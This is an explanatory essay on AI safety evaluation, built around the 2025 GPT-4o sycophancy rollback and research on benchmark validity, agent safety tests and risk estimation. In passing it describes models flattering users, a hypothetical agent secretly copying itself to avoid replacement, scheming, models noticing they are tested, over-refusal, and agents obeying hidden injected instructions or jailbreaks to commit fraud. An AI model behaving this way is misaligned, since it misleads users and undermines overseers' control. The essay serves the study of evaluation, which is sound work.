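# Benchmarks and qualitative assessment in AI safety evaluation

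## What do benchmarks and qualitative assessments each tell us?

AI safety evaluation is the systematic study of whether an AI system causes or could cause harm. Much of it relies on benchmarks, fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Evaluators run different systems through the same items and compare the scores. Qualitative assessment covers evidence that comes from interpretation, such as interviews with users, observation, unscripted probing of a system, close reading of its outputs and expert judgement. A developer may use both when deciding whether to release a system, and the two can support opposite decisions. That happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT.

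### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default language model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began rolling out a new version of the model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once that the chatbot had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered them and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's later, fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

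Before the release, OpenAI had four main kinds of evidence. One was an A/B test, in which a company gives two versions of a product to different groups of users and compares what they do.

| Evidence | What it recorded | Result before release |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on stored test sets for mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
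| Safety evaluations | Whether the model met a minimum bar, mostly on direct harm by malicious users, with some questions on subjects such as suicide and health | No obstacle to release |
| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Spot checks | Impressions of in-house experts who spent time talking with the model | Some said that it "felt" slightly off |

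None of these tests specifically tracked sycophancy. People at OpenAI had discussed the risk, and researchers there were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the company had not yet made that research part of its release process. The scores were good and users were happy, but a few experts were uneasy. OpenAI decided to release the update based on the users' response. A week later it called this the wrong decision. It concluded that the testers had noticed a problem the other tests missed, because the offline evaluations were too narrow to catch the behaviour and the A/B test lacked the signals to show it in enough detail.

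The A/B test was also unlikely to reveal that the model pleased people too much, because users judged it partly by the same kind of feedback used to train it. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which trained the model to give responses that users would approve of. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

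*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) shows that a model's accuracy and its users' approval can diverge widely. Naveed and Fain gave one model four sets of instructions. When a scripted user kept pressing for wrong answers, the version told to put accuracy above agreement scored 81.9% on a benchmark of truthfulness, the version without special instructions scored 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version scored 8.7%. About 400 people then each discussed policy questions or revised emails with one of the versions. They rated the most accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, so a company choosing by satisfaction alone would have discarded it. They rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the version without special instructions, so the evidence that users penalise candour is clearer than the evidence that they reward extra flattery.

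Accounts differ on how clearly testers warned OpenAI about sycophancy in April 2025. OpenAI writes that sycophancy did not come up explicitly in hands-on testing, where some experts worried more about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the version too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and opened a chat channel about sycophancy. If the testers had only a vague feeling, OpenAI lacked a way to turn it into a finding, but if they had named the fault, the company had the finding and gave it too little weight.

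OpenAI's promised changes to its launch process cover both possibilities. The company said it would treat hallucination (confident false statements), deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It would also give spot checks more weight in the final decision, add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try a model before release, and publish known limitations even for small updates.

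One case cannot show how often testers' unease is justified, and this one became famous because the launch failed. Estimating that would require testers' verdicts on many candidate versions, including those that worried them but caused no trouble and those that passed without comment but went wrong. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, a commentary on the episode, Lambert (2025) says that models that feel odd are common in development and that it can be very hard to identify what is off about them. If so, stopping a release whenever an expert feels uneasy might block a great many harmless ones. Lambert is fairly forgiving of OpenAI's choice because, by his estimate, the company had on the order of hundreds of signals to check, most of them looked strong, and researchers are trained to trust what they can measure.

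### From a construct to a score

Sycophancy is a construct, something that an evaluation is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. Evaluators therefore choose something they can observe, such as text, clicks or behaviour, to stand for it. This choice is called operationalisation, and the resulting quantity is a metric. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) sorts evaluations into three layers (the model, the people using it and the society around them) and distinguishes directed from exploratory evaluation. In a directed evaluation, the evaluator picks a target, operationalises it, takes a measurement and judges the result. In an exploratory evaluation, someone probes the system without a fixed test, and what they find may later become the target of a directed evaluation. OpenAI's offline evaluations were directed,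 and its spot checks were largely exploratory. The sycophancy tests it added afterwards were directed evaluations of something its experts had found by exploring.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend defining a concept before building the instrument that measures it, partly so that more people can have a say in the definition. Policymakers, users and members of affected groups can debate what should count as demeaning language, for example, but they will struggle to find that decision once an engineer has built it into a classifier.

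A benchmark has three parts: a set of items, a rule for scoring each response, and a method for aggregating the scores. *BetterBench* (2024) adds the condition that a research community adopts the combination of dataset and metric as a shared basis for comparison. OpenAI's in-house test sets may not meet this condition, but they have the same three parts.

The following item and its score are invented, but they follow the pattern of SycophancyEval, a benchmark that *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) describes. The prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the model correctly answers Canberra. A script then challenges the answer, as it does for every question in the set, by asking whether the model is sure and saying that the user doesn't think that is right. The model apologises and switches to Sydney. The item scores 1 because the model abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. It would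 have scored 0 if the model had kept its answer.

Suppose the benchmark has 200 such questions, and the model answers 160 correctly at first and abandons 40 of those answers. Dividing 40 by 160 gives a sycophancy rate of 25%. Dividing by all 200 questions would give 20%, but it would make less accurate models look less sycophantic, because they have fewer correct answers to abandon. If the 160 questions are a random sample of all questions of this sort, sampling error gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 32%, so another model at 22% is not clearly better.

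Real benchmarks involve more choices of this kind. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses a version of a test called SycEval in which the model receives four escalating rebuttals, from simple disagreement to a citation, and a second language model grades its answers. The metric counts only changes from right to wrong, since dropping a wrong answer under pressure is not a fault.

Any of these choices can leave out part of the construct. In the toy item, sycophancy means giving way on facts. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes replies that such a measure would miss. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", the model has contradicted the user and flattered them at once. The paper's metric, the action endorsement rate, is the number of replies that explicitly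 affirm what the user did, divided by the number that explicitly affirm or decline to affirm it. On posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, 11 models affirmed the writer's conduct in 51% of cases on average. This metric also leaves out some replies, those without an explicit verdict. On general advice questions, the median model's rate is based on 885 of its replies to 3,027 questions.

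A benchmark can also show an improvement but miss the problems that come with it. *FIGS* (2026) reports tests of eight recent models on 390 scenarios that invite sycophancy and 110 in which some validation is appropriate. An instruction to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's failures on the sycophancy scenarios from 27.4% to 3.1% but raised its failures on the validation scenarios from 0.9% to 15.5%. The 390 scenarios alone would have shown only the improvement. Because 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the model's first reply, a benchmark of single questions and answers would have missed most of them.

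### Validity and reliability

Validity is how well the evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a measurement. It describes the link between evidence and claim, as *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) stresses, so the same number can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. OpenAI's A/B test was reasonable evidence that the users who tried the update liked it, but weak evidence that the update was good for people over months of use. In its first statement, OpenAI admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

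Weidinger and colleagues distinguish two ways a test can lack validity. It lacks internal validity if it captures only part of what it is meant to measure, and external validity if it works where the evaluator built it but doesn't carry over to new situations. Benchmarks often fail in subtle ways, but the GPT-4o review's lack of internal validity was easy to detect. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, already discouraged sycophancy, so comparing it with the list of launch tests would have exposed the gap without any new data.

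A measurement is reliable to the extent that repeating it, or having someone else make it, gives the same result. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes an early October 2025 repeat of a sycophancy test that others had run in mid-August. The results for GPT-4o were about the same, but those for GPT-5 reversed completely. Since GPT-4o's results held steady, the test was probably not pure noise. The company may have altered GPT-5 in the meantime, or the test may be unstable for only some models. Either way, people could no longer rely on the August score for GPT-5, because it no longer described the product.

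High reliability does not make a claim valid. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose rankings barely change between runs, but whose items come from a tutorial site that was in the top-scoring models' training data. Its stable scores reflect memory more than skill.

### Qualitative research and casual impressions

Qualitative assessment ranges from interviews to close reading of a few transcripts. It suits questions that nobody has yet turned into a metric, such as how people try to use a system or why a reply feels wrong. OpenAI informally called its spot checks "vibe checks", which undersells them a little, since the testers were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec well. But the company's description also leaves much to the testers' judgment and mentions no shared protocol for what to try or how to record it.

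Disciplined qualitative work, unlike an impression, follows a procedure. Researchers decide whose experience or judgement they need, record what they saw, look for cases that contradict their interpretation, and let others check it. Wallach and colleagues describe one such procedure for judging whether a model's text demeans social groups. The evaluator first chooses the readers. Sociolinguists know the linguistic patterns, members of the groups bring their own experience, and crowdworkers cost less but may need more training. The evaluator then writes guidelines with examples and counterexamples, trains the readers, and runs a pilot to find ambiguous instructions. Researchers can also test how closely the readers agree. This procedure produces a count of patterns per text, so qualitative work can yield a quantitative measure.

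Reading a model's outputs can also change how evaluators interpret its score. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for a later model, records a statistically significant worsening in one category of prohibited sexual content. OpenAI's researchers read the outputs and judged the violations to be of low severity, which they could not have learned from the score alone. An outsider would need to see the outputs to check that judgement.

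### Numbers that do not come from benchmarks

Quantitative evidence consists of counts, rates or measured effects, and benchmarks supply only part of it. For language models, the appeal of benchmarks is largely practical. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from the US standards agency, recommends them especially where time, expertise or money is short, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every objective of an evaluation. An A/B test records users' choices instead of scoring responses to fixed items against an answer key. A randomised trial measures how a system affects people. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model were afterwards about 25% more convinced that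 they were in the right and about 10% less willing to make amends.

Usage statistics are another kind of evidence. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite an OpenAI analysis in which 0.07% of users, equivalent to some 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Unlike a benchmark score, that figure comes from real conversations, but it depends just as much on how someone chose to define what is measured, in this case which words count as a possible sign.

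By August 2025 OpenAI had measured sycophancy in two ways. On fixed messages that resembled real traffic, OpenAI reports a score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, on a random sample of replies to real users, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. Agreement between a benchmark and live data is stronger evidence than either alone. However, OpenAI had also rewarded the model in training for low sycophancy scores, and if similar graders produced all these figures, they may have missed the same kinds of sycophancy each time. OpenAI also does not give the starting prevalence for the live tests, so an outsider cannot work out how many sycophantic replies remained. Even with that number, somebody would have to decide how many are acceptable in a product with hundreds of millions of users.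 Weidinger and colleagues consider deciding whether a system is "safe enough" a normative step in every evaluation.

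## Why can a model score well on safety benchmarks and still cause harm?

A safety benchmark records how a model responded to a particular set of test items. Harm comes later, when people use the model, so a good score is reassuring only if several assumptions about what happens between testing and harm are true, and they often aren't. Benchmarks are still popular for good reasons, and a critic who wants developers to rely on them less has to say what would serve the same purposes.

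### What benchmarks do well

Anyone who has the items, the scoring rule and access to the model can rerun a benchmark, so outsiders can check a result they doubt. Benchmarks are also fairly quick to run. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety. The work included about 1,050 hours on H200 graphics chips, or roughly six weeks for a single chip. Interviewing the users of 53 models would take far longer. Since every model is tested on the same items, a buyer or regulator can also compare the results directly.

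Whether a benchmark's results can be repeated depends on the details of how it was run. Desai and colleagues compared some of their model rankings with those of HELM, an earlier large benchmarking project. On ten benchmarks the average rank correlation was 0.74, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On four others, which required free text to match a stored answer exactly, it was 0.25, probably because the two teams had prompted the models differently. Only three models appeared in both datasets, so neither figure is precise, but the gap suggests that repeating a benchmark requires a record of how it was run.

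A scoring rule fixed in advance also limits a developer's discretion. If a company has promised to hold back any model that fails more than 2% of a test, it cannot easily explain away a result of 4%. No such threshold applies to experts' concerns, which made it easier for OpenAI to release the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. The protection is weaker if the developer also chooses the test, the threshold and the grader.

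Benchmarks can find serious faults. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 safety benchmarks, including AgentHarm, which tests whether a model with simulated tools will carry out harmful jobs such as fraud. GPT-4o completed 48–55% of these jobs without a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safety training) and 73% with one. A bad score is stronger evidence than a good one because a model that commits fraud in a test can and will do so under at least some conditions, whereas a pass shows only that the model behaved safely on the items the evaluators tried.

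### Harms that the items leave out

A model that refuses 95% of the harmful requests in a benchmark can still do substantial harm if the benchmark leaves out harms that matter, if the score doesn't reflect the model's willingness to help with them, if the model acts differently in real use, or if the remaining 5% are common and serious in practice.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, examined how 210 safety benchmarks deal with such assumptions. They searched conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics, along with a preprint library, for papers that mention a benchmark together with a term such as "safety", "bias" or "red teaming". Two researchers coded ten benchmarks as a trial, compared their labels and helped revise the coding rules. The whole team then divided up the benchmarks, had a second person check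 each assignment, and settled disagreements by discussion. New batches revealed no new patterns after 160 benchmarks, but the team continued to 210 to be sure. This is a sensible way to find out what kinds of problem exist, but it does not produce a random sample, and Yu and colleagues treat the exact counts as indications of a trend.

One paper sorts 210 safety benchmarks by whether researchers are aware of a risk and whether they understand it. Of these, 170 test for well-documented risks with triggers chosen in advance, such as a stored list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 look for new forms of risk that researchers expect, for example by having software alter prompts until one works. Five test for problems that are well known elsewhere in machine learning but that safety tests usually overlook, such as the drop in performance when a model is given data unlike its training data. Only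 two look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. For one of these, researchers had a language model write the test questions and found sycophancy, among other things.

Some of this imbalance is unavoidable because people write fixed items about harms they already have in mind. Yu and colleagues accept that nobody can list the unknown harms, but argue that open-ended searching would find some of them. Without it, a developer can train a model against the familiar harms until its scores are excellent and learn nothing about other harms.

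In 143 of the 210 benchmarks, each test is a single exchange. These benchmarks cannot detect harms that build up over a conversation, as sycophancy often does.

### What a safety score measures

Even when a benchmark's items are about the right harm, its score may depend on something else. Researchers raised this problem before chatbots were in wide use. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Blodgett and colleagues examined four tests for stereotyping in language systems. Such tests compare how a system treats two nearly identical sentences, which may differ only in the social group they mention. Blodgett and colleagues found that it was often unclear what the tests were supposed to measure. The association in the paper's title, between Norway and salmon, may be common, but a system that reproduces it has not obviously harmed anybody. If a test counts such associations alongside demeaning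 ones, its total is hard to interpret.

Later work found the same weakness in many benchmarks besides stereotype tests. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested (the paper gives "harmlessness" as an example). Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

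These figures describe benchmarks in general, since only 8% of the papers (about 36) dealt with alignment, which means making a model's behaviour match human intentions and values. The review also left out tests that companies publish without peer review. Two reviewers read 46 of the papers independently and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), so a few percentage points either way should not change anyone's view.

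If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank models in roughly the same order, and their rankings should have less in common with those of benchmarks that measure something different. Desai and colleagues tested whether this holds by grouping benchmarks by concept, removing eight with formatting problems or too little difference between models, and comparing the rankings on the other 48. Capability benchmarks mostly produced similar rankings, but safety benchmarks often did not. Correlations within the groups for refusal, bias and detection of unsafe content were frequently close to zero or negative.

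Good benchmarks can agree weakly if they measure separate faults, since a model could be biased against women but not against an ethnic group. But part of each score comes from the method of testing. Desai and colleagues also found that a model's ranking on gender bias in one benchmark was more similar to its ranking on racial bias in the same benchmark than to its ranking on gender bias in a different one. Across benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did, especially when a language model graded the answers.

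BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, may partly measure how carefully a model reads. A BBQ-style question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A model that answers "John" may hold a stereotype, or it may just have read carelessly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. The average correlation was higher by 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.23. Accuracy on BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model, so an apparent reduction in bias may just be an improvement in reading.

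This is part of a wider pattern. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks rank models much as a general measure of capability does. A company could therefore present a more capable model as a safer one without working on safety. Two years later, using a larger set of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues found that rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour matched capability rankings more closely than they matched rankings on other tests of the same kind.

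Greater capability can also lower a safety score. In one fairness test, a model predicts from details such as race, gender and education whether a person earns more than $50,000, and is penalised for differences between groups. A model with more information about real inequality may do worse. A link with capability doesn't always make a score meaningless, because a more capable model may really make fewer dangerous mistakes. Desai and colleagues did not separate out general ability, so their results don't show how much of the overlap is a flaw in the tests and how much is a real connection between capability and safety.

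### When the score becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure loses its value once people start aiming at it. This can happen without cheating. Bean and colleagues explain that teams working on a popular benchmark keep the techniques that raise its score, and over time those techniques come to suit the benchmark more than the ability it is meant to measure. Test items can also leak into the text that developers use for training. Models tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did significantly worse on new questions of the same sort. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 186 use fixed data and are vulnerable to both problems.

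A developer can also often improve a model's safety scores by making it do less. A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a test of refusal. Refusal benchmarks could not detect excessive caution, so researchers built over-refusal benchmarks, which count the harmless requests that a model turns down. Desai and colleagues found that models with higher refusal scores tended to do worse on over-refusal. A reader therefore needs both scores to tell whether a model has become better at recognising harm or only more cautious.

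### From answers to actions

Many safety tests ask a model what it would do in an imagined situation. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) that the answers are poor evidence of what the model will actually do. In one item from TrustLLM, a widely cited test, the model is babysitting and can either expose the child to something potentially lethal or keep the child safe and entertained. A current model would almost certainly get this right, but it is unclear what that would prove.

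The argument is mainly about agents, which are language models connected to software, often called a scaffold, that supplies them with information, memory and tools and turns their outputs into actions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young illustrate the difference with an invented case. In the questionnaire version, the model reads that a new version will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and then has to say whether it would. In the agent version, the news of the replacement is in a cheerful email about an upgrade, among messages about lunch and a fire safety policy, and nobody mentions copying. To misbehave, the agent would have to notice the threat, think of copying itself, and do so in steps that may each look innocent. It would also see the result of each step and could adjust its plan. The scaffold also affects how the model reasons, because it adds memory and prompts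 the model to plan.

There is some evidence that models can behave safely in chat tests but not when they work as agents. Models that refuse a harmful request in conversation often carry it out as agents, even without a jailbreak. In one experiment, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which is another reason to doubt that they will behave the same way outside the test.

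Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary, and some of it shows that agents can do more than plain models, not that they tend to behave worse. A questionnaire might still rank models correctly while underestimating how often each one misbehaves. But anyone who relies on such a ranking needs to show that it is correct, and according to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, TrustLLM does not discuss the move from models to agents as a general limitation.

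Most benchmarks that test agents directly still differ greatly from real use. Li and colleagues found 40 of them, published between 2023 and early 2026. In 34, the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that may only imitate real services, and in 26 it has a fixed and limited set of tools. None of the 40 focuses mainly on whether an agent behaves consistently when the wording or circumstances change slightly, although such changes can have a large effect. In one test of scheming, in which an agent pursues goals that its overseers would not approve of, removing a single tool cut the scheming rate from 59% to 3%.

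Another 24 of the 40 tests measure only unsafe behaviour, not whether the agent can do useful work. An agent that refuses everything would pass these tests, and so would one that can't finish a harmful task. WASP, a test of web agents, calls the second case "security by incompetence". Attackers got agents to at least partly follow malicious instructions in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often lacked the skill to complete the attack. This protection disappears as agents become more capable.

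Li and colleagues also ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks. Some of the results are below, given as the percentage of cases with an unsafe outcome. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test whether an attacker can take control of an agent by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal rules to meet a performance target.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
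|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Li and colleagues found no sign that the rankings agreed across all four tests. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.10 (p = 0.94). They conclude that a developer's choice of benchmark can reverse the verdict on a model. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the four tests cover three different risks, and there is no reason to expect a model that resists hidden instructions to refuse to commit fraud too. Also, 10 of the 11 models in the calculation tied at zero on InjecAgent, so that test hardly ranks them.

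AgentDojo and InjecAgent cover the same risk, but three leading models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave in to every attack on one and to none on the other. Li and colleagues regard the AgentDojo result as genuine, partly because the models ranked similarly in four of its five simulated workplaces. But a scoring error, such as a reversed scale, would affect every workplace in the same way and leave the rankings just as consistent. Somebody should repeat the AgentDojo test before anyone draws conclusions about those models.

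### Repairing the measurement

Defenders of benchmarks can fairly reply that careful design would remove many of these faults. Bean and colleagues offer a design checklist that begins with a precise definition of the concept, a statement of what the definition leaves out, and separate scores for the concept's separate parts. AIR 2024, a benchmark of refusals, comes close to this standard. Its categories of harm come from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies, so readers can at least see whose idea of harm the score reflects.

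Designers can also measure the other abilities that an item requires and account for them. For BBQ, that would mean checking how often a model recognises unanswerable questions that have nothing to do with gender or race. Designers can keep some items private to guard against leaks, and write new ones as the old ones become less useful. Bean and colleagues also recommend counting and reading the wrong answers. If most of a model's failures on a bias test come from misreading, the test needs revising.

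Adding error bars is one of the easiest fixes. The zero failure rates on InjecAgent rest on 50 cases each, and Li and colleagues calculate that they are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 7%. For a product that handles millions of requests, that difference is very large. According to Yu and colleagues, 198 of their 210 benchmarks acknowledge uncertainty in some form, but typically in a disclaimer. Even a proper confidence interval accounts only for chance in which of many similar items were sampled, not for a badly chosen set of items or a grader that makes the same mistake every time.

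The most demanding fix is a validity argument, in which designers justify each step from definition to task, from task to items, and from score to the claim they want to make. Some of those steps can be tested. The comparison that counted against BBQ supported OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, whose rankings were much closer to those of other over-refusal tests than to any capability ranking. Desai and colleagues have published their data, so the designer of a new benchmark can run the same check by testing a few of the same models on it.

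These fixes may also make benchmarks less convenient. If bias or harmlessness is actually several loosely related things, an accurate benchmark will report several scores, and someone will have to decide how much each one matters.

### From failure rates to risk

Engineers who work on aircraft or power plant safety usually describe a risk by how likely a failure is and how bad it would be. Most AI safety benchmarks measure neither. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of 210 benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of items that a model passes or fails. That proportion depends on which items the designers included, so it isn't the probability of failure in use. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those justify their grades by citing earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The other 22 rely on the designers' own judgement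 or on labels from a language model, or don't explain their grades.

Yu and colleagues recommend borrowing from probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers break the path to an accident into stages and estimate the likelihood of each stage and the cost of the outcome. Their simplest proposal adjusts a benchmark result for how often people make the kind of request in question:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

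They illustrate the formula with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024. The refusal rates come from AIR 2024, and the prevalence figures come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot conversations. The last column shows the formula's result multiplied by a million.

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Expected non-refusals per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
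| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

Two of these results differ from those in Yu and colleagues' main table. For violence, the formula gives 0.194 × 0.0079, or about 1.5 × 10⁻³, but the table has 1.15 × 10⁻². For sexual content, it gives 0.152 × 0.0593, or about 9.0 × 10⁻³, but the table has 1.2 × 10⁻³. Their appendix swaps the two refusal rates, which gives 1.2 × 10⁻³ for violence and 1.15 × 10⁻² for sexual content, so one of the two tables evidently has the rates reversed. With either assignment of the rates, the result is higher for sexual content than for violence, by a factor of about six or about ten.

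At the rates in the table, the model refuses sexual requests slightly more often than violent ones, but it lets through about six times as many sexual requests because people make so many more of them. A developer who looked only at refusal rates would focus on violent requests.

The result is still a count of requests that the model did not refuse, not a measure of harm. AIR 2024 scores each response 0, 0.5 or 1, and only a clear refusal scores 1, so an ambiguous reply counts as a non-refusal along with a harmful one. The formula also assumes that the model would refuse real requests as often as it refused the test prompts. People who mention violence to a chatbot may be writing a thriller or asking about the news, and the model may rightly answer them. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that WildChat is not a representative sample of users. The formula leaves out severity too, although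 eleven answers about self-harm could easily do more damage than 9,000 pieces of erotic fiction.

In a second calculation, Yu and colleagues extend the estimate to financial cost. They multiply GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6% failure rate on copyright requests under a jailbreak by the share of real queries that contain a jailbreak (about 1%), the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit (about 0.2%), 3.65 million queries a year and a typical award of $31,591. The result is about $10,000 a year for a medium-sized service.

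They present this as a rough illustration, and the inputs are shaky. Nobody knows how many jailbreaks are about copyright, so the calculation counts all of them. The figure of $31,591 is the centre of the awards on a logarithmic scale, which is lower than the average when a few awards are enormous. If the awards follow a bell curve on that scale, as the calculation assumes, the average would be about 13 times higher and the expected cost would be well over $100,000. But critics can see each of these choices and replace it with a better one, which is harder to do when they are given only a failure rate of 0.6%.

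Yu and colleagues also built a small benchmark on how chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress, which shows how much a risk estimate can depend on facts about users. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, 12.5% of replies from each of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 fell short of the "good" threshold. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times larger for GPT-5.6 Sol. This measure multiplies the number of conversations by the severity of the situation and the shortcomings of the replies, and Yu and colleagues put ChatGPT's share of these users at 59% and Claude's at 3%. Their figures imply a burden per conversation of about 0.34 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 5. So from the same data, a company choosing a model for a school could reasonably prefer GPT-5.6 Sol, while a regulator could reasonably decide to inspect ChatGPT first.

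Some researchers doubt that this approach suits AI at all. Dobbe, whose objection Yu and colleagues discuss, argues that AI systems fail because of interactions between the technology, its users and the institutions around them, and that a model that assumes parts fail independently and at random will miss these failures. Yu and colleagues reply that the same is true of nuclear power and aviation, where engineers use such estimates to compare orders of magnitude and then add safety margins and qualitative analysis. This is a good reason to make rough estimates but a weaker reason to trust them, because those industries can check their numbers against long records of accidents and component failures, while developers of language models have only a few years of patchy data.

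### Which faults need evidence from outside the model

One way to sort the faults is to ask which ones evaluators could resolve if they had a record of how a model would respond to every possible input. With that record, they could find out whether BBQ measures bias or reading comprehension, whether a score holds up on new items, and how often an agent follows hidden instructions. Better measurement is the right remedy for these faults because it can bring evaluators closer to such a record.

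The record would not show how often people make each kind of request, which developers have to learn from usage data. It also would not show whether users believe an answer, whether they could have found it elsewhere, or what they do next. Researchers have to study people to learn these things, for example in a trial that tests whether a model's medical advice leads to better decisions.

Experts can only partly judge severity by reading a model's answers. When they grade an answer as dangerous, they are predicting its consequences, and only records of actual injuries, losses or complaints can show whether they predict well. People also disagree about the answers themselves. In one study that Yu and colleagues cite, men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did, and ratings also differed by ethnicity and political outlook. A benchmark that keeps only the majority's label hides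 this disagreement, and more data about the model would not settle whose rating to use.

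## What does the three-layer framework propose?

In October 2023, Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed sorting evaluations into three layers by what they study: the AI system itself (capability), the people who use it (human interaction), or the institutions, economy and natural environment around them (systemic impact). They argue that capability tests are necessary but never sufficient, because context determines whether a capability does harm. This idea comes from safety engineering, where it began with aircraft and missiles in the 1950s.

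### Accidents in which nothing fails

*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Its landing legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during descent, as engineers knew they would. As its requirements specified, the onboard software took these signals to mean that the craft had touched down. It shut off the engines too early, and the lander crashed. The legs and the software had both worked as specified, but the designers had not considered how the two would interact.

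Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, in contrast to a component failure accident, in which a part breaks. She separates reliability from safety. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can make its product reliably while poisoning the neighbourhood. An operator who ignores the official procedure is unreliable but may prevent an accident if the procedure is wrong.

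The interacting parts include people and organisations. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes how, before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA managers called safety the main goal, but all shuttle employees received a screensaver that counted down to a launch deadline. Under that kind of pressure, each employee could follow instructions exactly and still make the whole system less safe.

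Engineers traditionally listed the ways each part of a system could fail, checked each part, and treated the combined checks as an assessment of the whole. Weidinger and colleagues think this approach suits constrained industrial processes but not systems in which people and software interact freely. A benchmark checks one part of a system. For example, a test of medical accuracy would pass a chatbot that correctly states the adult dose of a medicine, even if a parent then gave that dose to a child.

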